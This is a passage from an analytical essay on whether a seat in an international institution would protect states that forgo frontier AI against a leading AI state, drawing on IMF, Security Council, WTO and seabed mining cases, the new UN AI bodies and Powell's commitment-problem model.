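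In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance praised the book's insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with its explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Proving that a member lost by joining is also hard, because it requires knowing how the member would have done if nobody had set up the institution. Mexico's government may have been sincere when it said that it wanted the agreement for its own sake.

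A forgoing state is in danger before the first vote. A leading AI state could start an arrangement with a few partners, then offer everyone else seats on terms they would once have refused. They might sign willingly, but that would be little evidence that the seats were worth having.

### Taking control when the stakes are high

Dominant states can also go round an institution without changing its membership or voting rules. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) finds that the same organisations have both formal governance, which works through votes and rules, and informal governance, which works through power and influence. On routine business the formal rules apply, and weaker members may have more say than their power would suggest. When the leading state has an urgent interest at stake, the other members let it take informal control.

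The other members put up with this because they want the leader to take part. *Controlling Institutions* defines an institution's legitimacy by whether states participate voluntarily, and a state's power by its outside options, meaning what it could obtain without the institution's agreement. A leader with good outside options could leave, so the others allow it some exceptions. The leader accepts fewer formal votes than its power might get it, because it doesn't expect to need them in an emergency. If it intervenes too often, the other members have less reason to take part, and the arrangement may break down.

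The IMF is the standard example. In February 1995, the Fund approved a loan of nearly $18 billion to Mexico, far more than its usual limits allowed. The United States wanted the loan urgently but had less than a fifth of the votes, and several European directors were unhappy enough to abstain. Stone observes that after the Cold War most of the shocks to international organisations came from American foreign policy interests.

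This makes an institution's record hard to interpret. A forgoing state might find that an AI body had followed its members' votes in 95 cases out of 100, on matters such as test standards and reporting forms. If the leading state had taken control in the other five, which concerned the release of its most powerful systems, the record would look good even though the forgoing state's seat had given it no say where it most needed one.

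### What can a veto extract?

A veto seems to be the best protection against informal control, since its holder can refuse in public. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) used game theory to show that a superpower's ability to act without the UN Security Council, alone or with an ally, helps it get agreements that other members would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of what the superpower most wants, so the veto still has some value.

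In a simplified example, 0 stands for no military action and 100 for everything the superpower wants. The veto holder wants as little action as possible. If the superpower can't act without approval, the veto holder refuses and the result is 0.

Now suppose that the superpower can act alone and get 100, but would lose 30 through reduced support and extra expense. Acting alone is then worth 70 to it, so it will reject any agreement below 70. The veto holder prefers 70 to 100, so the two can agree on something in between. Even if the veto holder bargains perfectly, it can move the result by only 30, the amount the superpower would lose by acting alone.

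| Cost of acting alone | What acting alone is worth to the superpower | The most that the veto can take off the result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Less than nothing | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Misjudging the burden of acting alone can prevent a deal. If the burden is 30 but the veto holder believes it is 60, the veto holder may insist on a result of 50. The superpower then refuses and acts alone. The veto holder gets 100 instead of a possible 70, and the superpower bears a burden it could have avoided. Voeten likewise finds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that every party would rather have avoided.

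A seat without a veto could be worth less still. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining over how to divide a benefit in a committee where only some members have vetoes. In every equilibrium, the members without vetoes get nothing, because the veto holders can play them off against one another. The article also studies two possible remedies, a deadline for the talks and more members without vetoes.

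Temporary members of the Security Council gain some benefit from their seats. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the Council. The increase was larger in years when the Council mattered more, and it disappeared after the country's two-year term. So a powerful state that wants to win will pay even for an ordinary vote, although a government that sells its vote isn't using it to restrain anyone.

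### Kosovo and Iraq

In 1999 Russia made clear it would veto any UN Security Council authorisation of force against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. NATO began bombing on 24 March without seeking authorisation. Two days later Russia put a resolution to the Council demanding an end to the attacks, and lost by 12 votes to 3. This example suggests that NATO lost little by going round the Council. Nineteen democracies had already agreed to act, and they supplied the bases, as well as much of the legitimacy that the Council would have provided.

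The veto regained some value when NATO wanted to end the war. Russia helped persuade the Yugoslav government to give in, and in June it voted for Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over the territory. But Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States recognised it the next day. In their introduction to a book on the Council, von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte write that the dispute left "lasting scars in Moscow".

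The Iraq crisis, which came after Voeten's article, followed his model closely at first. In autumn 2002 the United States threatened to act alone while negotiating with the Council for about eight weeks. All fifteen members then supported Resolution 1441, which gave Washington a final demand that Iraq disarm, and gave France and Russia new inspections and a text that didn't automatically authorise war. The Council would probably not have agreed to so much without the American threat, and Washington would have had no reason to accept the inspections if other members had no veto.

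In March 2003 France said it would veto a second Security Council resolution on Iraq, so the United States and Britain dropped it and invaded. Lau (2003) wrote in *United Nations Security Council Expansion* that the Council had been unable to prevent unilateral American action. But the occupation went badly, and the United States soon wanted more troops from its allies. Lau notes that most of these allies required a Council resolution first.

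Who paid for the two wars against Iraq may give a rough idea of what Security Council approval was worth to the United States. The Council authorised the Gulf War of 1991, and other countries covered about $54 billion of its $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States invaded without the Council's authorisation and paid for nearly all of the invasion itself. UN approval explains only part of the difference, because in 1991 much of the money came from Gulf states that Iraq had just attacked or threatened. Still, bypassing the Council cost the United States money, and Washington seems to have underestimated how much.

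Russia in 1999 and France in 2003 may have preferred to be seen opposing wars they couldn't stop. The simple example leaves out at least this motive, because it assumes that a veto holder cares only about the outcome and so should always accept a deal that moderates the superpower's action. Public opposition could be good politics for the veto holder, but it doesn't make the veto any better as protection.

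### Voting shares follow the states with alternatives

Outside options also affect how quickly the formal rules change. Phillip Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, compared the IMF with the World Bank. They make a good comparison because they were created at the same conference, are both in Washington, have nearly the same members, and weight votes roughly by economic size.

Members can find alternatives to the World Bank more easily than to the IMF. A country that wants to finance development can use regional banks or give the aid itself. A country in a currency crisis needs a very large sum quickly, and few lenders other than the IMF can provide it. Lipscy expected voting shares to follow economic power more closely at the Bank, because a member that felt underrepresented there could credibly threaten to take its money elsewhere, and he found that they did.

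Japan is the clearest case. It had the second-largest economy outside the Soviet bloc from about 1968. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but it was still fifth at the IMF, where members agreed only in 1990 to move it up to joint second with Germany. Japan also had a large aid programme and a leading role in the Asian Development Bank. When it proposed an Asian alternative to the IMF in 1997, the United States opposed the plan and it was never carried out.

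China fits the pattern less well, because the IMF was slower than the World Bank to increase China's voting share but increased it by more. The World Bank's members agreed in 2010 to raise China's share of the votes from 2.8% to 4.4%. The IMF agreed that year to raise China's share there to about 6%, but the change didn't take effect until 2016 because the US Congress delayed its approval.

A forgoing state should probably expect the same process to work against it. A leading AI state that could manage without an AI institution would be well placed to demand a larger share of the votes, and the forgoing state would struggle to resist because it would have few alternatives.

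### Does a larger lead loosen the constraint?

In *World Out of Balance*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2008) examine the constraints that the main schools of international relations expect a leading state to face, from hostile coalitions to the loss of legitimacy. They conclude that once power is concentrated enough in one state, most of these constraints stop having much effect on its security policy. This is nearly the opposite of Ikenberry's view that a wide gap in power improves the prospects for a binding settlement.

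Realists argue that institutions constrain a leading state less as it needs other states less. Institutionalists may answer that breaking one rule damages a state's reputation on every issue, so even a small violation would do it serious harm. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that governments judge a state separately on each issue. A country that ignores a trade ruling can still be a trusted military ally, so the leader can choose which rules to break.

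They think the United States should use its lead to reform institutions rather than abandon them, and they later wrote with Ikenberry in favour of keeping America's alliances. Their evidence comes largely from one country over less than two decades, which is too little to show how the constraints on a state change as its lead grows. The Iraq War supports their argument because no coalition formed to stop it, but it also partly weakens the argument, because the United States afterwards needed help it had expected to do without.

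### The price of going round

Powerful states often spend weeks negotiating resolutions, which they would have no reason to do if bypassing institutions had no drawbacks. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) explains that foreign governments and their publics can't easily tell whether a powerful state is dealing with a real threat or pursuing its own ambitions. The Security Council's members have different interests, so their approval is a sign that the aims are limited, and the state gets more support abroad.

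This gives a forgoing state's vote some value to the leader, but only while the vote is independent. Other countries learn very little from the approval of a government that always agrees or has sold its vote. Approval from a body of the leader's close allies would have the same defect, though NATO's proved good enough in 1999.

Researchers have also tried to measure the effect on voters. In a survey experiment reported in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) described a possible military intervention to Americans and randomly varied whether international organisations and Congress supported it. Because of the randomisation, differences in the answers can be attributed to the endorsements. International approval mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president and valued such organisations. This group is limited, but a president who needs a majority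 may need some of its members.

Chapman and Reiter (2004) examined American uses of force since 1945 and found that the president's approval rating rose by up to 9 points more when the Security Council supported the action. Some of that difference may arise because the Council tends to approve more popular wars.

In a Gallup poll taken days before the invasion of Iraq, nearly six in ten Americans favoured invading within the next week or two. Support fell to 54% if the UN Security Council rejected a resolution, and to 47% if the president didn't seek a vote at all. The government went to war without a vote, and Gallup then found 72% in favour. The earlier poll had suggested that bypassing the Council would reduce support by about 4 to 11 points, but the usual wartime surge in support more than offset this within a week.

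The political damage at home therefore looks modest and sometimes brief. The damage abroad can be greater, because foreign governments control things that the leading state needs. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, which forced the US Army to change its plans. A leading state that released an AI model after an institution voted against it would not need another country's territory, and the release might bring its own citizens visible benefits.

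### What the evidence says a seat is worth

The evidence shows that institutions sometimes matter, although some realist writing suggests they never do. The rules on oil tankers changed what shipowners did, the Council's members got inspections into Resolution 1441, and the United States came back to the Council for help within months of ignoring it. Mearsheimer's own phrase, "on the margins", is consistent with these cases.

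A more careful realist claim is that a seat in an institution is worth as much as a dominant state would lose by going round that institution. This follows almost directly from Voeten's model, is consistent with Stone's account of outside options, and explains why the same Russian veto was nearly useless in March 1999 and useful in June. Institutionalists can mostly accept the claim, since they think institutions give states more to lose by acting alone. They still disagree with realists about how much a dominant state would lose, and whether it would still lose that much after a large shift in power.

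The claim needs two corrections. First, the leader acts on what it expects to lose by going round the institution, and it may be wrong, as Washington seems to have been over Iraq. A veto can then fail to stop a leader that later regrets ignoring it. Second, what the leader would lose depends partly on the institution itself. If Jervis is right, years of working through an institution can change what a leader wants and which capabilities it has, which makes going round it less attractive when a dispute arises. A forgoing state therefore has a reason to want its seat early, before the leader has built the systems they are likely to disagree about.

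## What happened to weaker states' votes when strong states could do without them?

Weaker states have had votes in the world trade system since the 1940s and in the regime for deep-sea mining since 1994. Since 2025 they have also had a place in two UN bodies on AI. For each case, this section describes what the rules gave weaker states, what let strong states do without them, what the strong states did, and what the votes could still achieve afterwards.

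### How the largest traders left their own treaty

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 gave each member one vote. In practice its members decided by consensus, so a measure passed if nobody present objected. The most-favoured-nation rule also protected weaker members, by requiring each member to offer all the others the lowest tariff it offered to any of them.

In *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, Steinberg (2009) explains that for most of GATT's first 35 years the large members bargained mainly with one another and cared little about access to small markets. Developing countries, which made up half the founding negotiators, could keep their tariffs high and still benefit from the cuts large economies made for each other.

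Steinberg had argued earlier, in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), that consensus was closer to "organized hypocrisy" than to a veto for every member. When members bargain by the rules, none agrees to a loss, so the result leaves each of them at least as well off as before. When they bargain with power, the large economies use leverage from outside the rules, and a small state may consent to a result that harms it. He finds that GATT's members opened their negotiating rounds by bargaining under the rules and closed them by bargaining with power. This makes sense, because only closing a round creates binding law. The large members kept the consensus rule partly because they learned from the talks what others wanted, which helped them set the agenda.

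The strong states' power in GATT came from the size of their markets. In GATT's early years, the United States produced about 65% of the members' combined output. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40% and the European Community's had passed 20%, so the United States increasingly needed Europe's agreement. The two began to settle matters between themselves, then with Canada and Japan, and often presented the result to the other members as already decided.

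The Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 was the hardest test of developing countries' right to refuse agreements. The United States and the European Community wanted a package that included several agreements most developing countries had previously rejected. Under the consensus rule, those countries could have kept rejecting them.

In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a plan they called "the power play". The United States and the European Community would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new treaty, the GATT of 1994, which had the same substance but was legally separate. They would then owe most-favoured-nation treatment only to countries that accepted all the main agreements of the new World Trade Organization (WTO). A country that refused could keep its vote in the old GATT, but it would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

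The WTO opened in January 1995, and nearly all of GATT's members joined within about two years. Nobody had broken a rule or taken away a vote. This was what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", used here by states leaving an institution rather than founding one from scratch.

The weaker states that had to accept the package also gained something from it. Rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas by 2005, and weaker states got a court they could use without the defendant's permission. Under GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could block the case, or block the ruling if it lost. The WTO ended both kinds of blocking and added an Appellate Body to correct legal errors (Goldstein and Sykes 2025, *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*).

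### What votes at the WTO could still do

The WTO kept the consensus rule, which helped weaker states in November 2001. The United States and Europe wanted to launch a new round of trade talks in Doha after an attempt in Seattle had failed two years earlier. African and other developing countries wanted a declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, for example by letting local firms copy patented medicines in an emergency. The United States had resisted this but accepted a strong text, probably in part because it needed these countries' consent to the new round. Another reason was that American officials had themselves considered overriding the patent on an antibiotic after the anthrax attacks that autumn.

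After the Doha Round began, developing countries blocked much of what the United States and Europe proposed. Steinberg attributes this partly to a change in tactics. Previously, coalitions had united around a single issue, and a large economy could break one up by offering a member a better deal on that issue. In the Doha Round, developing countries combined many issues into one common position, so each member had something to lose by defecting. They could now effectively veto proposals, but they still couldn't make rich countries do what they wanted.

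The large economies turned from the WTO to preferential trade agreements. By 2009 about 400 such agreements made since the WTO's creation were in force, and the American ones covered nearly a third of US trade. Steinberg expected these agreements to also protect the smaller partners. Each contained its own most-favoured-nation clause, so if the United States and Europe left the WTO, they would still owe those partners access to their markets. He thought this made a second power play impossible.

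This reading of the law was sound, but in 2025 the United States raised tariffs on nearly every country, including Australia and South Korea, with which it had such agreements. Goldstein and Sykes say that by disregarding its tariff limits and the most-favoured-nation rule, the United States made an "informal exit" from the WTO. American firms and states challenged many of the new tariffs in American courts, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck them down because the president had exceeded his powers under American law. He soon introduced others under a different law, but the court had at least forced him to change course, which the WTO had not.

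### Steel, cotton and gambling

In the clearest case of a dominant state backing down, the United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel after losing at the WTO. President George W. Bush had imposed the tariffs, of up to 30%, in March 2002, and they were due to last three years. The European Union and seven other members complained, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body, its appeals court, ruled against the United States. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, choosing products such as Florida citrus that came from states important to Bush's re-election. He lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, days before the EU's were due to begin.

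Bush said that the tariffs had done their job. American manufacturers that used steel had also been complaining about its price, so the ruling was not the only pressure on him. But the timing strongly suggests that the threat mattered.

The EU is not a weak state, so this case alone provides little evidence of what a small country could expect. Two other disputes are useful comparisons because they involved the same defendant and the same rules.

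| Dispute | Main complainant | Retaliation at stake | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs | European Union | About $2.2 billion of trade | Lifted the tariffs within a month of losing its appeal |
| Cotton subsidies | Brazil | About $830 million in the first year | Left subsidies in place for years, but paid a Brazilian cotton fund about $147 million a year from 2010 and $300 million to settle in 2014 |
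| Ban on foreign online gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | $21 million a year | Kept the ban |

Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, won its WTO gambling case against the United States in 2005. The United States responded by withdrawing the commitment it had broken. WTO rules allow this if the withdrawing member compensates the others, and the United States reached settlements with the EU, Japan and Canada but not with Antigua. In 2013 the WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate by suspending American copyrights and other intellectual property. This was a cleverer threat than tariffs, which would mostly have hurt Antigua's own shoppers, but it didn't change the US position either.

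All three complainants had the same right to sue, and all three won, but the American response was weaker when the complainant could retaliate less. Three disputes can't establish a general rule, especially since American politics differs between steel, cotton and gambling. But all three went through the same institution, so differences between institutions can't explain the pattern, as they could in a comparison across organisations.

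The court probably made the European and Brazilian threats more effective. After a WTO ruling, every government knew who was in the wrong and how much retaliation was fair, so the complainant could retaliate with less risk of starting a trade war. Institutionalists expect this kind of effect. It adds to the leverage a state already has, but Antigua had very little.

### Ninety-eight refusals

The court then lost its appeals tier. Governments appointed Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any member could block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all appointments. According to the European Union's diplomatic service, guaranteed access to binding appeals ended on 11 December 2019 (*EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). President Biden didn't lift the block. His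 administration wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of wider reform, according to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

On 23 June 2026, the United States refused for the 98th time a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). In April, American officials had explained their position by saying that members had not addressed fundamental US concerns about the dispute settlement system (USTR, 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*).

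A government that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and so leave the dispute without a binding result. The United States did this in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) notes that Washington had refused to fill the body's vacancies at the meeting where it appealed.

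Weaker states' own success may have contributed to this outcome. Steinberg observed in 2009 that judges were making more of the law because members could no longer agree on new rules, and that developing countries joined together to block proposals to rein the judges in. Goldstein and Sykes describe how the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against American measures on import surges, dumping and Chinese state-owned firms, and expected later panels to follow these rulings. The United States couldn't change the underlying rules without the consent of every other member, including China, but it could block the appointment of judges.

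Goldstein and Sykes conclude that it was foolish to try to restrain powerful countries with rules that couldn't adjust to political shocks. A forgoing state might conclude from this that a strong veto should come with some flexibility, such as a right for the leading state to suspend a rule temporarily in return for compensation.

Naidu (2025) disputes the suggestion that the trade system treated the United States badly. *Rewriting Trade History*, a working paper for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues that Washington consistently shaped the trade rules and benefited from them. If so, a few defeats on matters its voters care about may turn a leading state against an institution that serves it well overall.

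Since 2020, the EU, China, Brazil and other WTO members have preserved appeals among themselves through a substitute arrangement, which Japan and Britain have since joined. It protects a small member in a dispute with China or the EU, but not in one with the United States.

### The seabed majority

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the ocean floor that belong to no state. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared this area the "common heritage of mankind" and put its minerals under an International Seabed Authority (ISA). Developing countries had a large majority at the conference that wrote the Convention, and they used it effectively.

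Every member would have a vote in the Authority's Assembly. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private miners would have to sell it their technology on commercial terms. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Some years after mining began, three-quarters of the members could change the system for everyone, including states that disagreed.

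The United States voted against the Convention, which passed by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions, and most other industrial states declined to ratify it. The industrial states had the only companies capable of deep-sea mining, and several passed their own laws to license those companies, starting with the United States and West Germany in 1980. They also agreed among themselves to avoid overlapping claims. Metal prices were low, so none of them was in a hurry to start mining.

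Developing countries were under more time pressure. The Convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so it would take effect a year later. Nearly all of the sixty ratifying states were developing countries, and they were about to control an Authority with no miners to regulate and few members able to pay for it.

So they negotiated the agreement of July 1994, which removed the duty to sell technology, the production limits and the power of three-quarters of the members to impose changes. It also ended the promised funding for the Enterprise. The 1982 text formally remained in place, but the new agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. The old majority voted for this reduction in its own power when the UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

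The voting rules changed too. The Authority's main decisions pass through a Council of 36 states, divided into chambers. The largest consumers of the metals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the largest exporters each have a chamber of four. When the Council can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision that the other 33 want.

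If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the Council's members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. A developing country can vote against a plan, but the plan can still pass even if most of the Council opposes it.

The revision brought in most industrial states, including Germany, Japan and Britain, as intended. Developing countries had given up a great deal to bring in the United States as well, and the agreement reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy. But the US Senate has never approved the Convention, so the United States has never taken the seat.

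### What the smaller majority could still block

The votes that remained still had some value. When a company from an industrial state applies for an area, it usually has to set aside a site of equal value for developing countries or the Enterprise. Several small Pacific states have sponsored exploration in such sites. In 2021 one of them, Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, used a clause in the 1994 agreement to give the Council two years to finish the rules for commercial mining. Nauru was working with The Metals Company, a Canadian-led firm that wanted to start mining.

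The Council missed the deadline because too many members objected. In 2024 the Assembly voted 79 to 34 to replace the Authority's secretary-general, whom critics considered too friendly to the industry. By July 2026 more than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, supported a moratorium, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts but had still not finished its rules for commercial mining.

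In this period, weaker and middle-sized states stopped something a well-financed company wanted. They were able to because the company needed the Authority's permission.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, which bypasses the International Seabed Authority, where weaker states have a vote. The Metals Company applied within a week. By September 2026, NOAA had certified the company's application to explore, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Conservation groups then sued, arguing that the agency had kept relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

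Other firms have followed. A second company's application passed an early legal check in June (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). By October, the areas claimed under American law rivalled the areas licensed by the Authority in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*).

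The United States never joined the treaty, so it isn't breaching its terms, and its government has long held that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas. Most other states disagree, and China, France and the Authority's secretary-general condemned the 2025 order. In July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors were violating their obligations, a request aimed mainly at subsidiaries of The Metals Company. The Authority can threaten to end the contracts those subsidiaries still hold, but the threat weakens once an American permit can replace a contract.

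Members could do more as suppliers and customers than as voters. The Convention forbids them to recognise mining rights claimed outside the Authority. In 2025, The Metals Company's plans relied on a ship owned by Allseas, a Swiss-based company, and on processing in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the Convention. If their governments barred firms from taking part, The Metals Company would have to find or build replacements. Neither government had barred them when the American process began, perhaps because both want good relations with Washington and Japan wants the metals.

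### What can states decide in the UN's AI bodies?

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts, so member states have a say in who sits on it. No more than two experts may share a nationality, which limits the two leading AI states to four between them.

Members have far less power over AI itself. The panel assesses evidence and must not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a meeting, and its two chairs write a summary afterwards. Neither body's mandate covers military uses, the subject on which a weaker state might most want a vote.

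The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from AI's abilities to its economic effects. The experts warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Such reports are of some use to a government with few AI specialists, since a leading state can weaken another government's seat by keeping that government uninformed. But the panel can't order a company or a government to disclose anything.

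Even this advisory role is politically delicate. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure to be believed. He thinks bodies that lose this balance also lose their authority.

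The Dialogue's chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released a summary in September. It identified areas of broad agreement, notably the protection of children, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The same analysis argues that including all countries on equal terms makes the process legitimate but also pushes members towards the few things that nobody opposes. New chairs are preparing the May 2027 session, where they are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which would still fall well short of a binding decision.

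In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's experts, with only the United States and Paraguay against. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

China voted for the panel and praises the UN's role. It has also built its own AI organisation outside the UN, and Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy is a founding member. China gives up little by supporting the UN bodies while they can't restrict what Chinese companies build, so it isn't yet clear whether Beijing would accept a decision it opposed.

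### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI states have dealt with the more sensitive subjects between themselves. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI.

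After Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that Washington now calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other.

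Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

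These results are thin, and a defender of the UN could fairly say that the direct talks have produced no more binding rules than the Dialogue has. But other countries were not part of the talks on military AI. They would suffer from a war that began with an AI error, yet they had no vote on the incident channel and no right to be consulted about it.

There is no public evidence that any weaker state's seat has changed what Washington or Beijing did. The best candidate is the incident channel, because at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, AI company leaders and Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for better incident reporting. But Bessent had already raised the channel with Chinese officials the previous weekend. Xi's promise of "human control" the day after the meeting closely matched language used there, though Chinese officials had used similar phrases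 before.

Pakistan, an elected member of the Council and a founder of China's AI organisation, used its seat at that meeting to oppose American policy. Its foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as an attack on US controls on chip exports. Easing those controls was also one of Xi's main requests that week. Pakistan could put its objection on record, but China had something to bargain with and didn't need a seat in any institution to win a concession. In October 2025 Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned firms, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

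The lack of influence so far is only weak evidence about what a forgoing state could expect, because the UN bodies are about a year old and their founders gave them no power to make decisions. A treaty with binding votes on the release of frontier AI models would be a different kind of institution. But its designers would have to persuade the United States to accept it, and the United States voted against a panel that can only write reports.

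### When did a vote count?

These three cases are a poor guide to how often strong states bypass weaker ones. Trade and the seabed are well known partly because the confrontations were dramatic. If a leading state quietly drops a plan because it expects to lose a vote, historians may never hear of it, so famous cases probably understate what votes achieve. The United States is also the main strong state in all three, as it was when NATO bypassed the Security Council over Kosovo. Another leading state might behave better or worse.

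The cases are more useful for showing how votes lose and regain their value. Having many states on one side made little difference by itself. One hundred and thirty governments have asked almost a hundred times for new judges on the WTO's Appellate Body, without success. The 130 states that voted for the seabed rules in 1982 had to give up the most ambitious ones in 1994, before commercial mining had begun.

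Votes gave states influence when the strong state wanted something they could withhold. At Doha it wanted consent to a new round of talks. The Metals Company wanted a licence that, until 2025, seemed to be available only from the International Seabed Authority. In the steel dispute, Bush wanted to protect exporters in US states where he needed votes. In each case the rules helped weaker or rival states use their leverage together or at the right moment, but did little for them once the strong state had another market, another source of licences or no interest in a new deal.

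It also mattered who in the leading state felt the loss. Florida's citrus growers could complain to a president who wanted to win Florida. Antigua's threat was too small to make any comparable group of Americans demand a settlement. A state that wants its vote on AI to count would therefore need to be able to withhold something valued by people who can influence the leading state's government.

In these cases, weaker states had leverage mostly because the strong state depended on them economically before the dispute and couldn't quickly find substitutes. A state that forgoes frontier AI would keep some of this leverage through its consumers, minerals or factories. But it would give up whatever leverage its own frontier AI might have provided, and the leading AI state could use AI to look for substitutes for the rest.

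## When does a growing lead make a promise of future influence worthless?

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have the power and the interest to break. A leading AI state may sincerely want to give others a say in return for their restraint, but everyone knows it will be stronger when it has to keep its promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much such a state can credibly promise, and when this is too little for the other side to accept.

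### What a rising state can promise

War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may miss it if they misjudge each other's strength or intentions. Powell shows that bargaining can fail even when both sides know everything relevant, including how power will shift.

Suppose two states divide a benefit every year, such as the income from a technology, and state 1 is growing stronger relative to state 2. They can agree on how to divide this year's benefit, but no agreement about next year's is binding. Either state can stop bargaining and use force to secure a share permanently, although this destroys part of what they are dividing.

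State 2 will never be in a better position than it is today. To keep it from using force now, state 1 has to offer at least as much as state 2 could secure by force. State 1 can hand over this year's entire benefit. It can also promise a share of later years, but state 2 won't believe a promise that leaves state 1 with less than it could take by force when the time comes, so the stronger state 1 is about to become, the less it can credibly promise.

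To put this in symbols, let the benefit be worth 1 each year, and let δ be the value today of one unit that arrives next year. The whole flow is then worth

B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ),

which is 20 if δ is 0.95. Write M1(t) and M2(t) for what each state could secure by force in year t. Next year state 1 could secure M1(t+1), so it can credibly leave state 2 no more than B − M1(t+1). Its best credible offer today is

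1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

If state 2 can get more than this by acting now, it will:

M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

Because 1 + δB equals B, the right-hand side is the same as B − δM1(t+1). Rearranging, and subtracting M1(t) from both sides, gives Powell's breakdown condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side is how much state 1's power grows in a year. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the whole flow minus what the two states could secure separately by force. If the growth exceeds the surplus, bargaining must break down.

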